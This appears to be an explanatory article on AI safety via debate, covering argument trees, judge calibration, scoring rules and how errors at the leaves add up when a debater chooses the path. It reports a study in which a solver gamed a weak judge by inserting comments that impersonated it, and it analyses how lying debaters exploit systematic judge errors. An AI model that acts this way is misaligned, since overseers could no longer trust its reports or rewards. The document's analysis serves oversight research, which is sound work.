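# How confident the judge must be at the leaves of an AI safety debate

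## How a debate reduces a large question to one small judgment

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people can neither answer nor check unaided. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge, either a person or a model that imitates one, decides who argued better. The decision sets both debaters' rewards, and the game is zero-sum, so one gains what the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Much of the later theory has kept their plan of breaking a large dispute into smaller ones until a single small claim remains for the judge to decide.

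Debate is meant to keep human feedback useful as tasks get harder. If a task is easy, a person can demonstrate it and the system can copy them. Nobody can demonstrate some tasks, such as a robot doing a backflip, but people can still recognise a good attempt. For harder tasks even that fails, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its claim may itself be hard to judge and may have flaws of its own. In a debate, the two systems keep responding to each other until they reach something the judge can settle.

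### The game

Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance the debater who gave the most useful true information. Developers train the debaters by self-play, as they do with Go programs. Copies of one model debate each other many times, and the model is rewarded for whatever wins. Since human time is expensive, a second model can learn to predict the human judge's decisions and make most of them instead.

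Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the single claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Where that holds, a debater who wants to win should tell the truth. They stated that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

The running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists the beaches, the prices or the other destinations, because each just picks the best available reply to the last point. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway ("no, Hawaii!") loses. The debate stops when the losing side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. It doesn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge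 may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer, having forgotten about the passport.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments at OpenAI, pointed out that a win is evidence for an answer only if the other debater was raising the relevant criticisms. The method relies on many debates, rather than one verdict, to give a training signal that favours correct answers.

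### From a code change to a library version

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer form of debate and gives a software example that shows how much a debate can narrow a question. An AI system writes a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes to a program, submitted for review. The request is large and complex, and an expert would need a long time to read it properly.

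So a second AI system acts as reviewer and looks for faults. It claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program relies on), and claims that the library function does not do what the coder says it does. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the documentation describes a different version of the library from the one in the production environment, where the program actually runs.

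The judge can look up the answer about the version without understanding the pull request, and that answer decides the reward for the whole pull request. The judge doesn't examine anything the reviewer left unchallenged, so if another function had a worse bug, the reviewer should have challenged that function instead.

### Trees and leaves

The structure behind such a debate is an argument tree. The original claim stands at the top, the root. It splits into subclaims, each of these splits again, and so on down to claims small enough for the judge to decide directly. Those are the leaves. The depth d is the number of times claims split on the way down, and the width q is the number of subclaims per split. A full tree has q^d leaves, the number of judgments that Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give for the brute-force method of checking every one. The number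 grows quickly:

| Width q | Depth d | Leaves q^d | Leaves the judge decides in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 6,561 | 1 |

Nobody has to write the tree out. Debaters usually produce it as they go, and only along the path they follow. Barnes described it to Filan as one debater holding the tree in mind while the other walks down it in search of a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent searches and still ends at a sound leaf, that is evidence about the whole tree. (There is a second tree, the game tree of every move either debater could make. It is related to the argument tree, but the leaf counts here refer to the argument tree only.)

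Irving and colleagues used counting primes as an example, though the numbers here are not theirs. Alice claims that 173 of the integers from 0 to 1,023 are prime. The true count is 172, with 97 below 512 and 75 from 512 upwards. Alice must give a count for each half. If her two counts add up to 173, at least one is wrong, and Bob names a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten halvings, the interval contains a single number, and Alice has given a false count for it. The judge has done a few additions and now tests whether that number is prime. This is the tree of width 2 and depth 10.

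Arguments in ordinary language don't divide so neatly. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes trials at OpenAI in 2019 in which people played the debaters, mostly on physics puzzles. In free-form debates, the dishonest side could often dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak part of its case, so the researchers set explicit rules for narrowing the debate. Each debater supports a claim with two to four subclaims, within 250 characters, and objects to parts of the other's argument. The other debater concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The last round should concern something very narrow, and the judge's view of it decides the entire debate.

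### AND nodes, OR nodes and who moves

A split also needs a rule for how the subclaims determine whether the claim above them holds. At an AND node, the claim holds only if every subclaim holds. For example, "The function returns the right value on this input" is an AND over the steps of the trace. The debater who attacks the claim chooses the next subclaim to debate by pointing to one they say is false. At an OR node, one true subclaim is enough, so the debater who defends the claim chooses which one to argue. For example, the coder might support a claim about a library by either citing its documentation or running a test.

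(The same split can look like either kind, depending on whose claim one writes down. "Every function in this pull request works" is an AND, and its denial, "some function is broken", is an OR over the same functions. The reviewer picks the function in both cases.)

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to show how two debaters can walk down a circuit of AND and OR gates to one input, which the judge reads. Suppose the claim at the root is false and the honest debater attacks it. If the root is an AND, at least one subclaim is false, and the honest debater picks it. If the root is an OR, all the subclaims are false, so the dishonest debater can only pick a false one. Either way the next claim is false, and the same reasoning repeats until the debaters reach a false leaf. With AND and OR swapped, the same argument shows that a true claim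 with an honest defender leads to a true leaf. The judge therefore picks the right winner by judging that one leaf correctly.

AND and OR are the simplest rules. Li and colleagues also use a majority vote, in which a scientific claim counts as true if most of the correct published papers support it.

### Completeness and soundness

In this literature, an honest debater follows the truthful strategy set by the rules, which is to give the correct answer, split it correctly, and contest what is false. Good rules must be complete, meaning that an honest debater with a good argument can win, and sound, meaning that a dishonest debater cannot benefit from a false argument.

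*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines two probabilities, completeness c and soundness s, for a debate over a yes-or-no question in which debater A argues for yes and debater B for no. Completeness c means that if yes is correct, an honest A gets a yes verdict with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness s means that if no is correct, an honest B keeps the probability of a yes verdict to at most s, whatever A does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it. Ideally, c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. A constant gap between c and s is also enough, because one can repeat the debate and take the majority outcome.

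### The judge as an oracle

To prove such results, theorists model the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a small question and returns yes or no. Nobody can work out its answers by reading code, because there is no readable code for human judgment. Li and colleagues write that all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgment this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that, in training, a query by the judge stands for asking a human rater, while a query by a debater stands for the model's prediction of the rater's answer.

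The black box is also why there are two debaters. A single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of very hard mathematical facts, but the main theorems showing this fail once the computation includes calls to a black box. Competition between provers restores some of the checker's ability to verify such computations.

In the best-known result, Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Alone, H can answer questions in the class P, problems that are easy to compute. If one AI system can give H a piece of evidence x, the class grows to NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check. With two debaters and two moves, the answer is yes if there is an x from Alice such that H accepts for every reply y from Bob. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number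 of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Examples include finding perfect play in Go with a limit on turns and counting the primes in a range far too large to check number by number.

The authors called this an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Apart from a small experiment with images of digits, they had no measurements yet. They also noted that the theorem assumes judges who are "limited but free of error" and debaters with unlimited computing power. The walk down the tree depends on both assumptions. The honest debater has to know which subclaim is false, which in the prime example means counting the primes in each half correctly, however long the numbers get. The judge then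 has to decide the leaf correctly.

### When the oracle can be wrong

Irving and colleagues thought there must be some threshold of judge performance above which debate is limited almost solely by the ability of the AI systems. They did not know whether people are above this threshold, and gave no figure for it. OpenAI's 2018 public announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate*, acknowledges that people might judge even the simplest disputed facts poorly, because they lack the ability or are biased.

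Later theory only partly relaxes this picture. The 2023 model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows a random oracle, which may answer yes to a question on one occasion and no to the same question on the next, with each answer independent of the others. This is a reasonable model of a judge who is unsure, but it is less helpful for a judge who is mistaken, because it defines the correct answer to the large question in terms of the oracle's answers. In the pull-request example, the library version doesn't depend on the judge's answer, so the judge can misread it.

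Some recent work allows for human error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person checking a single model's argument. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn from the verdicts what the judge accepts. For any constant m above 1, it constructs problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most m mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to m times k. These problems are worst cases built for the proof, but they show that a few wrong verdicts can do more than a little damage.

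In the pull-request debate, a judge who misreads the version number gives the reward for the whole code change to the wrong side, even if the honest debater made no mistake in the earlier steps. How often can a judge be wrong at the leaves, or how unsure can the judge be, before honesty stops being the winning strategy? Is the answer the same for a tree with 1,024 leaves as for one with 6,561?

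## Accuracy, calibration and margin at a single leaf

Suppose the pull-request debate has come down to one leaf, the claim that the production environment runs a certain version of the library. "The judge is confident" could mean four things. The judge may usually be right about such claims (accuracy). The judge may state a high probability, whether or not the claim is true (stated confidence). The judge's stated probabilities may match how often the claims are true, so that claims given 90% are true 90% of the time (calibration). Or the judge may give true claims higher probabilities than false ones (discrimination).

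Four invented judges show that a judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Each sees 1,000 leaves, 500 true and 500 false, and gives the probability that each one is true. The undecided judge says 50% every time. Half the claims are true, so this judge is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help tell true claims from false ones. The overconfident judge picks the right side 80% of the time and always claims to be 99% sure. It is accurate but badly calibrated, because it gets one verdict in five wrong while its stated confidence allows for one in a hundred. The calibrated judge is also right 80% of the time, and says it is 80% sure. The timid judge gives every true claim 40% and every false claim 30%. These numbers separate true from false perfectly, but if the judge has to give a verdict, it calls every leaf false and is wrong half the time.

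Real judges can also be overconfident. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people judge debates about short stories that only the debaters had read. When these judges were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

Accuracy also misleads when most leaves are true. If 900 of the 1,000 claims are true, a judge who accepts everything is 90% accurate but can't tell a true claim from a false one. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) scores judges separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. A dishonest debater who defends a false claim will bring the judge false leaves, and high accuracy on a mostly true sample is weak evidence that the judge will reject them.

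### When honesty pays

Let two debaters disagree about a leaf, one of them truthfully. The judge picks a side, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If the judge errs with probability e, the honest debater expects 1−e and the liar expects e. The margin in favour of honesty is the difference, 1−2e. It is positive for any e below one half. (This calculation comes from no source, like the others below that name none. It assumes that e is the same for true and false claims, and for every argument a debater might use.)

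At e = 0.2 the margin is 0.6. At e = 0.4 it is 0.2, and at e = 0.49 it is 0.02. The honest debater still wins 51 debates in 100 at e = 0.49, but if lying is slightly easier for a model to learn, that could outweigh the margin.

A judge may accept false claims and reject true ones at different rates. If the judge accepts a false claim with probability a and rejects a true one with probability r, a debater wins with probability 1−r when defending a true claim and a when defending a false one. The advantage of defending a true claim is therefore 1−a−r. For the judge who accepts everything, a is 1 and r is 0, so the advantage is zero despite the 90% accuracy. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances the worse error when training a single model, because the model learns that flawed reasoning is fine, while false rejections only withhold a reward. In a zero-sum debate, false rejections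 are just as bad, because the reward withheld from the honest defender goes to a dishonest attacker.

### The liar chooses the lie

The weak assumption is that e is a fixed number. Suppose ten lies are available at a leaf. Nine of them fool the judge 5% of the time, and the tenth fools the judge 60% of the time. The average error rate is 10.5%, which would give honesty a margin of 0.79. But a trained liar uses the tenth lie every time, so the margin is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. The margin disappears once the best lie works half the time, however poor the other nine are. The e that matters at a leaf is therefore the error rate against the best lie that training can find. For the same reason, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

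Models do learn such lies in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the solver had no opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. When a critic argued against each solution, the solver did not learn to do this, and the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

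In early runs without a word limit, the critic also won on almost all problems by writing longer and longer criticisms, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. So a true claim can lose, and e depends on the rules of the debate as well as on the judge.

A critic that can identify the right answer may still struggle to convince the judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge was too hard to sway or too noisy.

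Kovařík and Carey offer a warning sign that anyone can check without knowing the right answers. The debater who speaks last can make bold claims that nobody will answer, so if swapping the order of the speakers changes their rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

### Turning a judgment into a reward

A forced verdict doesn't record the judge's uncertainty, since the winner scores 1 whether the judge is 51% or 99% confident. Instead, each debater's score can be the probability that the judge gives to their side. If the judge gives Alice 75%, Alice scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25, so the total is still 1.

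A scoring rule can also grade the judge by turning a stated probability and the true answer into a score. The rule is proper if no other statement has a better expected score than the judge's actual belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one. A rule that uses the probability given to the true answer as the score is not proper. A judge who believes a claim is 70% likely expects a score of 0.58 from saying 70% and 0.70 from saying 100%, so this rule encourages exaggeration.

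The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the claim is true with probability q and the judge says p, the expected penalty is

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q),

which is smallest when p = q. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. It is never above zero, and it punishes a confident mistake much more heavily than the Brier score does. Michael and colleagues prove that it is strictly proper. Stating a distribution P when the true one is Q costs the judge, on average, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, which is zero only when P and Q are equal.

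Here are the results for the four invented judges under each method, on the 500 true and 500 false leaves. The undecided judge tosses a coin when forced to give a verdict. Logarithms are base 2.

| Judge | Honest margin, forced verdict | Honest margin, reward equal to stated probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
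| Overconfident | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.20 | −1.34 |
| Calibrated | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.72 |
| Timid | 0 | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.92 |

Honesty has no margin when the reward depends on the timid judge's verdict, but it has a small one when the reward equals that judge's stated probability. Under the second reward, honesty has a larger margin with the overconfident judge than with the calibrated one, although both are right equally often. So honesty can have a margin at a single leaf even when the judge is poorly calibrated. Calibration matters because it helps other people decide how far to rely on a verdict, and here the overconfident judge does worse than the undecided one on the logarithmic score. Human judges also did poorly in three of the four settings that Michael and colleagues tested. Their average score, which included a small penalty for each extra round, was worse than a coin toss at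 the start would have earned. Only debates between humans did better.

Scoring a judge requires knowing the true answer, so scoring rules can be used to train and test judges on leaves with known answers, but not to set the debaters' rewards at a leaf that nobody else can decide. Michael and colleagues did reward each debater with the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, but this makes the game no longer zero-sum. The two debaters' scores add up to −2 when the judge is at 50-50 and to about −6.7 when the judge is 99% sure, so together they do best if the judge stays undecided.

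*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared three rewards for debaters: the judge's confidence, its logarithm, and its log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the confidence). Plain confidence did slightly better. Models trained on the other two rewards won 41% and 42% of their debates against the model trained on it. These win rates don't show which reward makes the judge most accurate.

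### A judge who holds out

Samuel Bowman, who worked on debate at New York University and Anthropic, describes a stricter judge in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. The debaters' rewards depend on the judge's confidence, but the judge stays at 50-50 until one side has given fully satisfactory reasons, even if that side has argued better than its opponent. Bowman accepts that many debates will end without an answer, as long as the answers reached are right.

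Suppose the calibrated judge must decide 100 leaves and gets 20 wrong, for a margin of 0.6. Now suppose the same judge requires better evidence, decides only 40 leaves and gets 2 of those wrong. The error rate among the verdicts falls from 20% to 5%, but the margin also falls, to 0.36, because the 60 undecided leaves give each side one half. People who need to rely on the verdicts will prefer the stricter judge, but the debaters get a weaker signal from each debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested a milder version, in which the experimenters discard verdicts below a chosen level of confidence. At every level, the human judges' remaining verdicts were more accurate when they had heard a debate than when they had heard a single adviser.

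Holding out also limits what a strong lie can gain. If the judge stays at 50-50 whenever the liar uses the tenth lie, the margin rises from −0.2 to zero. But a liar who would lose a clear debate now gains half a point by making it unclear. One could punish both sides for confusing the judge, but that can keep the judge from hearing about a real flaw. Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an argument by Kovařík in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater points it out if confusion means a draw, but keeps quiet if confusion means that both sides lose.

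A judge can also be right to stay at 50-50 and still reward a wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey consider a yes-or-no question whose answer depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. Until the debaters have revealed every feature, 50% is the only reasonable belief. If debaters score higher for answers closer to the judge's final belief, and there are too many features for either of them to reveal alone, their best answer is "50%", although the truth is yes or no.

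### Asking more than once

If a judge is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the majority can be wrong. For n independent judgments, each wrong with probability e below one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2n(½−e)²) = exp(−nm²/2),

where m is the margin 1−2e. With judgments that are each 60% accurate, 231 of them bring this below 1%. The table gives the smallest odd number that does so at other levels of accuracy.

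| Accuracy of one judgment | Margin | Judgments for a majority error below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 27 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 231 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 923 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 23,027 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. The bound is conservative (at 60% accuracy, a normal approximation gives about 130 judgments), but the approximation scales the same way. In principle, any accuracy above one half is enough at a leaf if the errors are independent and the judgment can be repeated enough times.

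Taking the majority of repeated judgments improves accuracy mainly when the errors are independent. Suppose two judges are both right 60% of the time. The first has an independent 60% chance of being right each time it judges a leaf. This error is random, and taking the majority of 231 repetitions nearly removes it. The second is always right about 60% of the leaves and always wrong about the other 40%. This error is systematic, so the majority of 231 repetitions is still right about exactly 60% of the leaves. A spot check with one judgment per leaf can't distinguish the two judges, but repeated judgments of the same leaf can, because only the first judge's answers vary.

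Repeating a judgment can even make accuracy worse. If a lie fools the judge 60% of the time, a single judgment is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 231 independent judgments is right less than 1% of the time. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from their judge for every reward, and the solver without a critic still learned to exploit it. Averaging eight samples from one model reduces random variation, but not the errors the model makes consistently. Using different judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

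Bowman warns that people may make systematic errors, repeating the same mistake on some topics or types of argument however often someone corrects them. If such deep flaws exist, Bowman says of the method, "none of this works". Bowman suspects that careful judges eventually learn to avoid each fallacy, but says there isn't good evidence either way.

### Why believe either debater?

Demski objects that, in the standard argument for debate, a judge deciding a question about a huge tree has to take the debaters' claims about large computations as true until someone refutes them. This amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest. Demski sees no sound basis for that assumption and thinks a judge should weigh each claim on its merits.

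The prime-counting debate shows where the objection applies. Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, and the debate ends at her claim that 511 is prime. The judge finds that 511 is 7 × 73, which requires no trust in either debater. But 173 could still be right, because Alice might also have missed a prime somewhere else, and the two errors would cancel. To reject 173, the judge has to accept the counts that Bob left unchallenged.

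The judge needs Bob to be willing and able to find Alice's mistakes, but doesn't need him to be honest. The zero-sum reward makes Bob willing. How confident the judge should be in the root claim depends on his ability. Suppose the judge starts at 50% on the root, errs at leaves 5% of the time, and has just judged the final leaf true. Assume that a true root leads to a true leaf, and that if the root is false, Bob reaches a false leaf with probability k and otherwise ends at a true one. If k = 1, the judge should now be 95% sure of the root. If k = 0.5, the judge should be about 66% sure, and if k = 0, still 50%, although the judge is equally accurate at the leaf in all three cases.

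Some evidence suggests that k is often low. Early in training, the critic in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues frequently conceded, so its silence meant little. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Debate improved the judgments in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. It didn't help in the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge and the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony, summarising it without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit Demski's advice to judge claims on their merits.

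Demski's own proposal drops the zero-sum game. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one. If it does, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so a beaten debater should concede rather than keep arguing to get the last word. In the comments, Rohin Shah points out that no such rule can make honest play the only stable outcome if every argument, honest or dishonest, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge, because nothing in the game would then distinguish honesty from dishonesty. Demski agrees, but hopes that honest rebuttals will at least be easier to find in training.

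Bowman avoids the assumption by asking the judge to check everything. When an audience member asked what happens if both AI systems miss the same flaw, Bowman answered that the judge must verify the sources and the logic, and that a successful case will often be close to a proof. Bowman concedes that this fails on questions where even the simplest correct argument is too complex for any human judge, which are the questions Irving and colleagues wanted a tree for.

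## How leaf errors add up when a debater chooses the path

Take a true claim that is the AND of 1,024 leaves, such as "every step of this calculation is right". All the leaves must then be true. Suppose the judge would wrongly reject each leaf with probability 1%, independently of the others. Someone who tests the judge on randomly drawn leaves will measure an accuracy of about 99%.

A dishonest debater who attacks the claim doesn't draw leaves at random. At an AND node the attacker chooses the next subclaim, so the attacker can steer the debate to any of the 1,024 leaves, and needs only one that the judge will reject. The probability that at least one exists is 1 − 0.99^1,024, or 99.997%. On average there are about ten. (Like the other calculations below that name no source, this one comes from none.)

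In competitive debating between people, a speaker loses points for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues deliberately chose a different rule for AI debate, where a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, because otherwise a short debate could not settle a large tree. This rule also allows one misjudged leaf to defeat a true claim.

### The error rate that a tree allows

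Let N be the number of leaves the attacker can reach, and let δ be the acceptable probability that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. With independent errors, the requirement is

1 − (1−e)^N ≤ δ, so e ≤ 1 − (1−δ)^(1/N) ≈ δ/N.

The approximation is good when δ is small. For 1,024 leaves and δ = 5%, e must be about 0.005%, or one mistake in 20,000 leaves. For the tree of width 9 and depth 4, which has 6,561 leaves, e must be about 0.0008%. A tree made only of AND nodes has N = q^d leaves, so each extra level divides the permitted error rate by the width.

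Even confirming such a rate is hard. If a judge makes no mistakes on n test leaves, its error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. For the tree with 1,024 leaves, the judge would have to evaluate about 60,000 test leaves with no mistakes.

An error rate of δ/N is enough even if the errors are not independent, because the probability of misjudging at least one leaf is never more than the sum of the error probabilities for each leaf. Dependence can only relax the requirement. Suppose the 1,024 leaves form 32 groups of 32, and the judge is either right about a whole group or wrong about all of it. At e = 1%, the probability of at least one misjudged leaf is 27.5%, compared with 99.997% if the errors are independent. If the judge is either right about all 1,024 leaves or wrong about all of them, the probability is 1%.

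### Which errors a debater can exploit

The attacker benefits only if a misjudged leaf exists and the attacker finds it. Suppose the attacker can predict the judge's verdict on only some of the leaves. The table gives the probability that at least one of these is misjudged, again with e = 1%.

| Leaves whose verdicts the attacker can predict | Probability of finding a misjudged leaf |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
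| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,024 | 99.997% |

Debaters can gain this knowledge in training, by facing the same model of the judge thousands of times.

The attacker can't learn to predict truly random errors. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of error each time it judges a leaf, the attacker wins 1% of the time whichever leaf they pick, even in a tree with a million leaves. The δ/N rule therefore applies to systematic errors. A majority vote can greatly lower the measured error rate without making the judge any more reliable on the attacker's best leaf.

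The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how a lying debater can steer a judge toward particular errors. The judge was a small neural network that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits. In the debates, an honest program and a lying one each named a digit and took turns revealing three pixels each. The successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which stopped the honest program from showing black where an 8 would be white.

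The honest program still won on 88.9% of the images, although the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to convince the judge. The honest program also chose pixels, and both programs searched for their moves with full access to the judge, so both could find out what would convince it.

### When the honest debater chooses too

In a tree made only of AND nodes, an honest defender never chooses the path. If the levels alternate between OR and AND, the honest debater defends a true OR node at the root by choosing one of its two subclaims. Each subclaim is an AND node, where the liar chooses one of two, and the levels keep alternating down to an AND level just above the leaves. Suppose that all the leaves are true, so every option open to the honest debater is sound. Suppose also that the judge's errors are independent across leaves and that both debaters know which leaves the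 judge will get wrong.

Let p be the probability that the honest debater loses at a leaf. At the AND node above two leaves, the liar wins if the judge is wrong about either one, which has probability 1−(1−p)². At the OR node above that, the honest debater loses only if both options lose. Two levels therefore turn p into

(1−(1−p)²)².

Starting from 0.10, the error goes to 0.036, then 0.005, then 0.0001. Starting from 0.45, it goes to 0.49, then 0.54, and keeps rising towards 1. The threshold between the two is the value that stays the same. Setting p = (1−(1−p)²)² gives p = p²(2−p)². Dividing by p and rearranging gives

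p³ − 4p² + 4p − 1 = (p−1)(p²−3p+1) = 0.

The only solution strictly between 0 and 1 is (3−√5)/2, or about 0.382. If the judge gets fewer than 38.2% of the leaves wrong, a deeper tree makes the verdict at the root more reliable. A small error rate p falls quickly, because every two levels turn it into about 4p².

This equation is decades older than AI debate. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) gives it for any width b as x = (1−(1−x)^b)^b. The threshold is the one solution between 0 and 1, and it falls towards zero as b grows, from about 0.318 at width 3 to about 0.176 at width 9. A wider tree gives both debaters more options, but when the liar chooses last, the judge has to be more accurate.

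If the honest debater makes the last choice instead, two levels turn p into 1−(1−p²)², and the threshold rises to 0.618. The judge could then be wrong about 60% of the leaves and the honest side would still win almost every debate in a deep enough tree. *Random Minimax Game Trees* (Devroye and Kamoun, 1996) describes a similar effect in a random game, where the limiting value depends on which player moves last. A debate's designer can't use the higher threshold, because nobody knows beforehand which debater will be honest. If the judge tosses a coin for each leaf and both debaters know the results in advance, then in an alternating tree of ten levels with an AND level at the bottom, the attacker chooses last and wins 98% of the time, whether the root is true or false. Kovařík and Carey treat a large advantage for the last speaker as a warning sign, and this is one way it can arise.

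### Spare arguments

So far, the honest debater has had two sound options at every OR node, but often there is only one. In the pull-request debate, the coder may have only one piece of good evidence for what the library function does. The honest debater then has to use it, even if the judge would find a false alternative more convincing.

If each OR node has only one sound option, having a choice there no longer helps. Two levels then turn an error probability of p into 1−(1−p)², which is about 2p when p is small, so the error roughly doubles every two levels.

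| Sound options at each OR node | Error at the leaves | After 2 levels | After 4 levels | After 6 levels | After 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | about 0 |
| Two | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| One | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| One | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The doubling agrees with the δ/N rule. In a ten-level alternating tree with one sound option at each OR node, the liar chooses at five levels and can reach 2^5 = 32 of the 1,024 leaves, so N is 32.

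Depth and size alone therefore don't determine how accurate the judge must be. The three trees below all have width 2, depth 10 and 1,024 leaves. In each, a true root should lose at most 5% of the time.

| Tree | Highest permitted error at a leaf |
|---|---|
| AND nodes only | 0.005% |
| Alternating, one sound option at each OR node | 0.16% |
| Alternating, two sound options at each OR node | 32% |

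Most real arguments probably fall between the last two rows. Suppose the honest debater has only one sound option at a fraction s of the OR nodes and two at the rest, with the two kinds of node mixed at random. If the liar has two options at each AND node, each pair of levels multiplies a small error by about 2s. The error shrinks with depth if s is below one half, so the honest debater needs a spare sound argument at more than half of their choices. If the liar has q options at each AND node, the factor is qs, and s must be below 1/q. With nine options, the honest debater needs a spare sound argument at about eight in nine of their choices.

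To use a spare argument, the honest debater must also know which of the sound arguments the judge will accept. The next table shows how the result of a two-level debate depends on who can predict the judge's mistakes, when all four leaves are true and the judge gets each one wrong 10% of the time.

| | Liar can predict the judge's errors | Liar chooses blindly |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater can predict them | 3.6% | 1.8% |
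| Honest debater chooses blindly | 19% | 10% |

If only the liar can predict the judge's errors, the honest debater does no better with two sound options than with one, and loses 97% of the time after ten levels. Self-play should give the debaters similar knowledge of the judge, since both are copies of one model. But it doesn't guarantee that the honest debater knows which subclaims are sound, and in some arguments nobody can find the flawed subclaim.

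The judge's errors on the backup argument must also be independent of errors on the original argument. If the coder can cite two web pages about the library, but one was copied from the other, a judge who misreads the first will probably misread the second.

### Minimax search with noisy leaves

Researchers working on game-playing programs met the same problem around 1980. A chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions there with a rough formula called the evaluation function. It then works back to the current position by minimax, taking the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's. If the game can only be won or lost, the program's turns are the OR nodes of the alternating tree and the opponent's are the AND nodes. The program evaluates every leaf and a debate visits only one, but the error at the root is the same if both debaters know what the judge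 will say at every leaf, because they then steer towards a leaf with the value that minimax gives the root.

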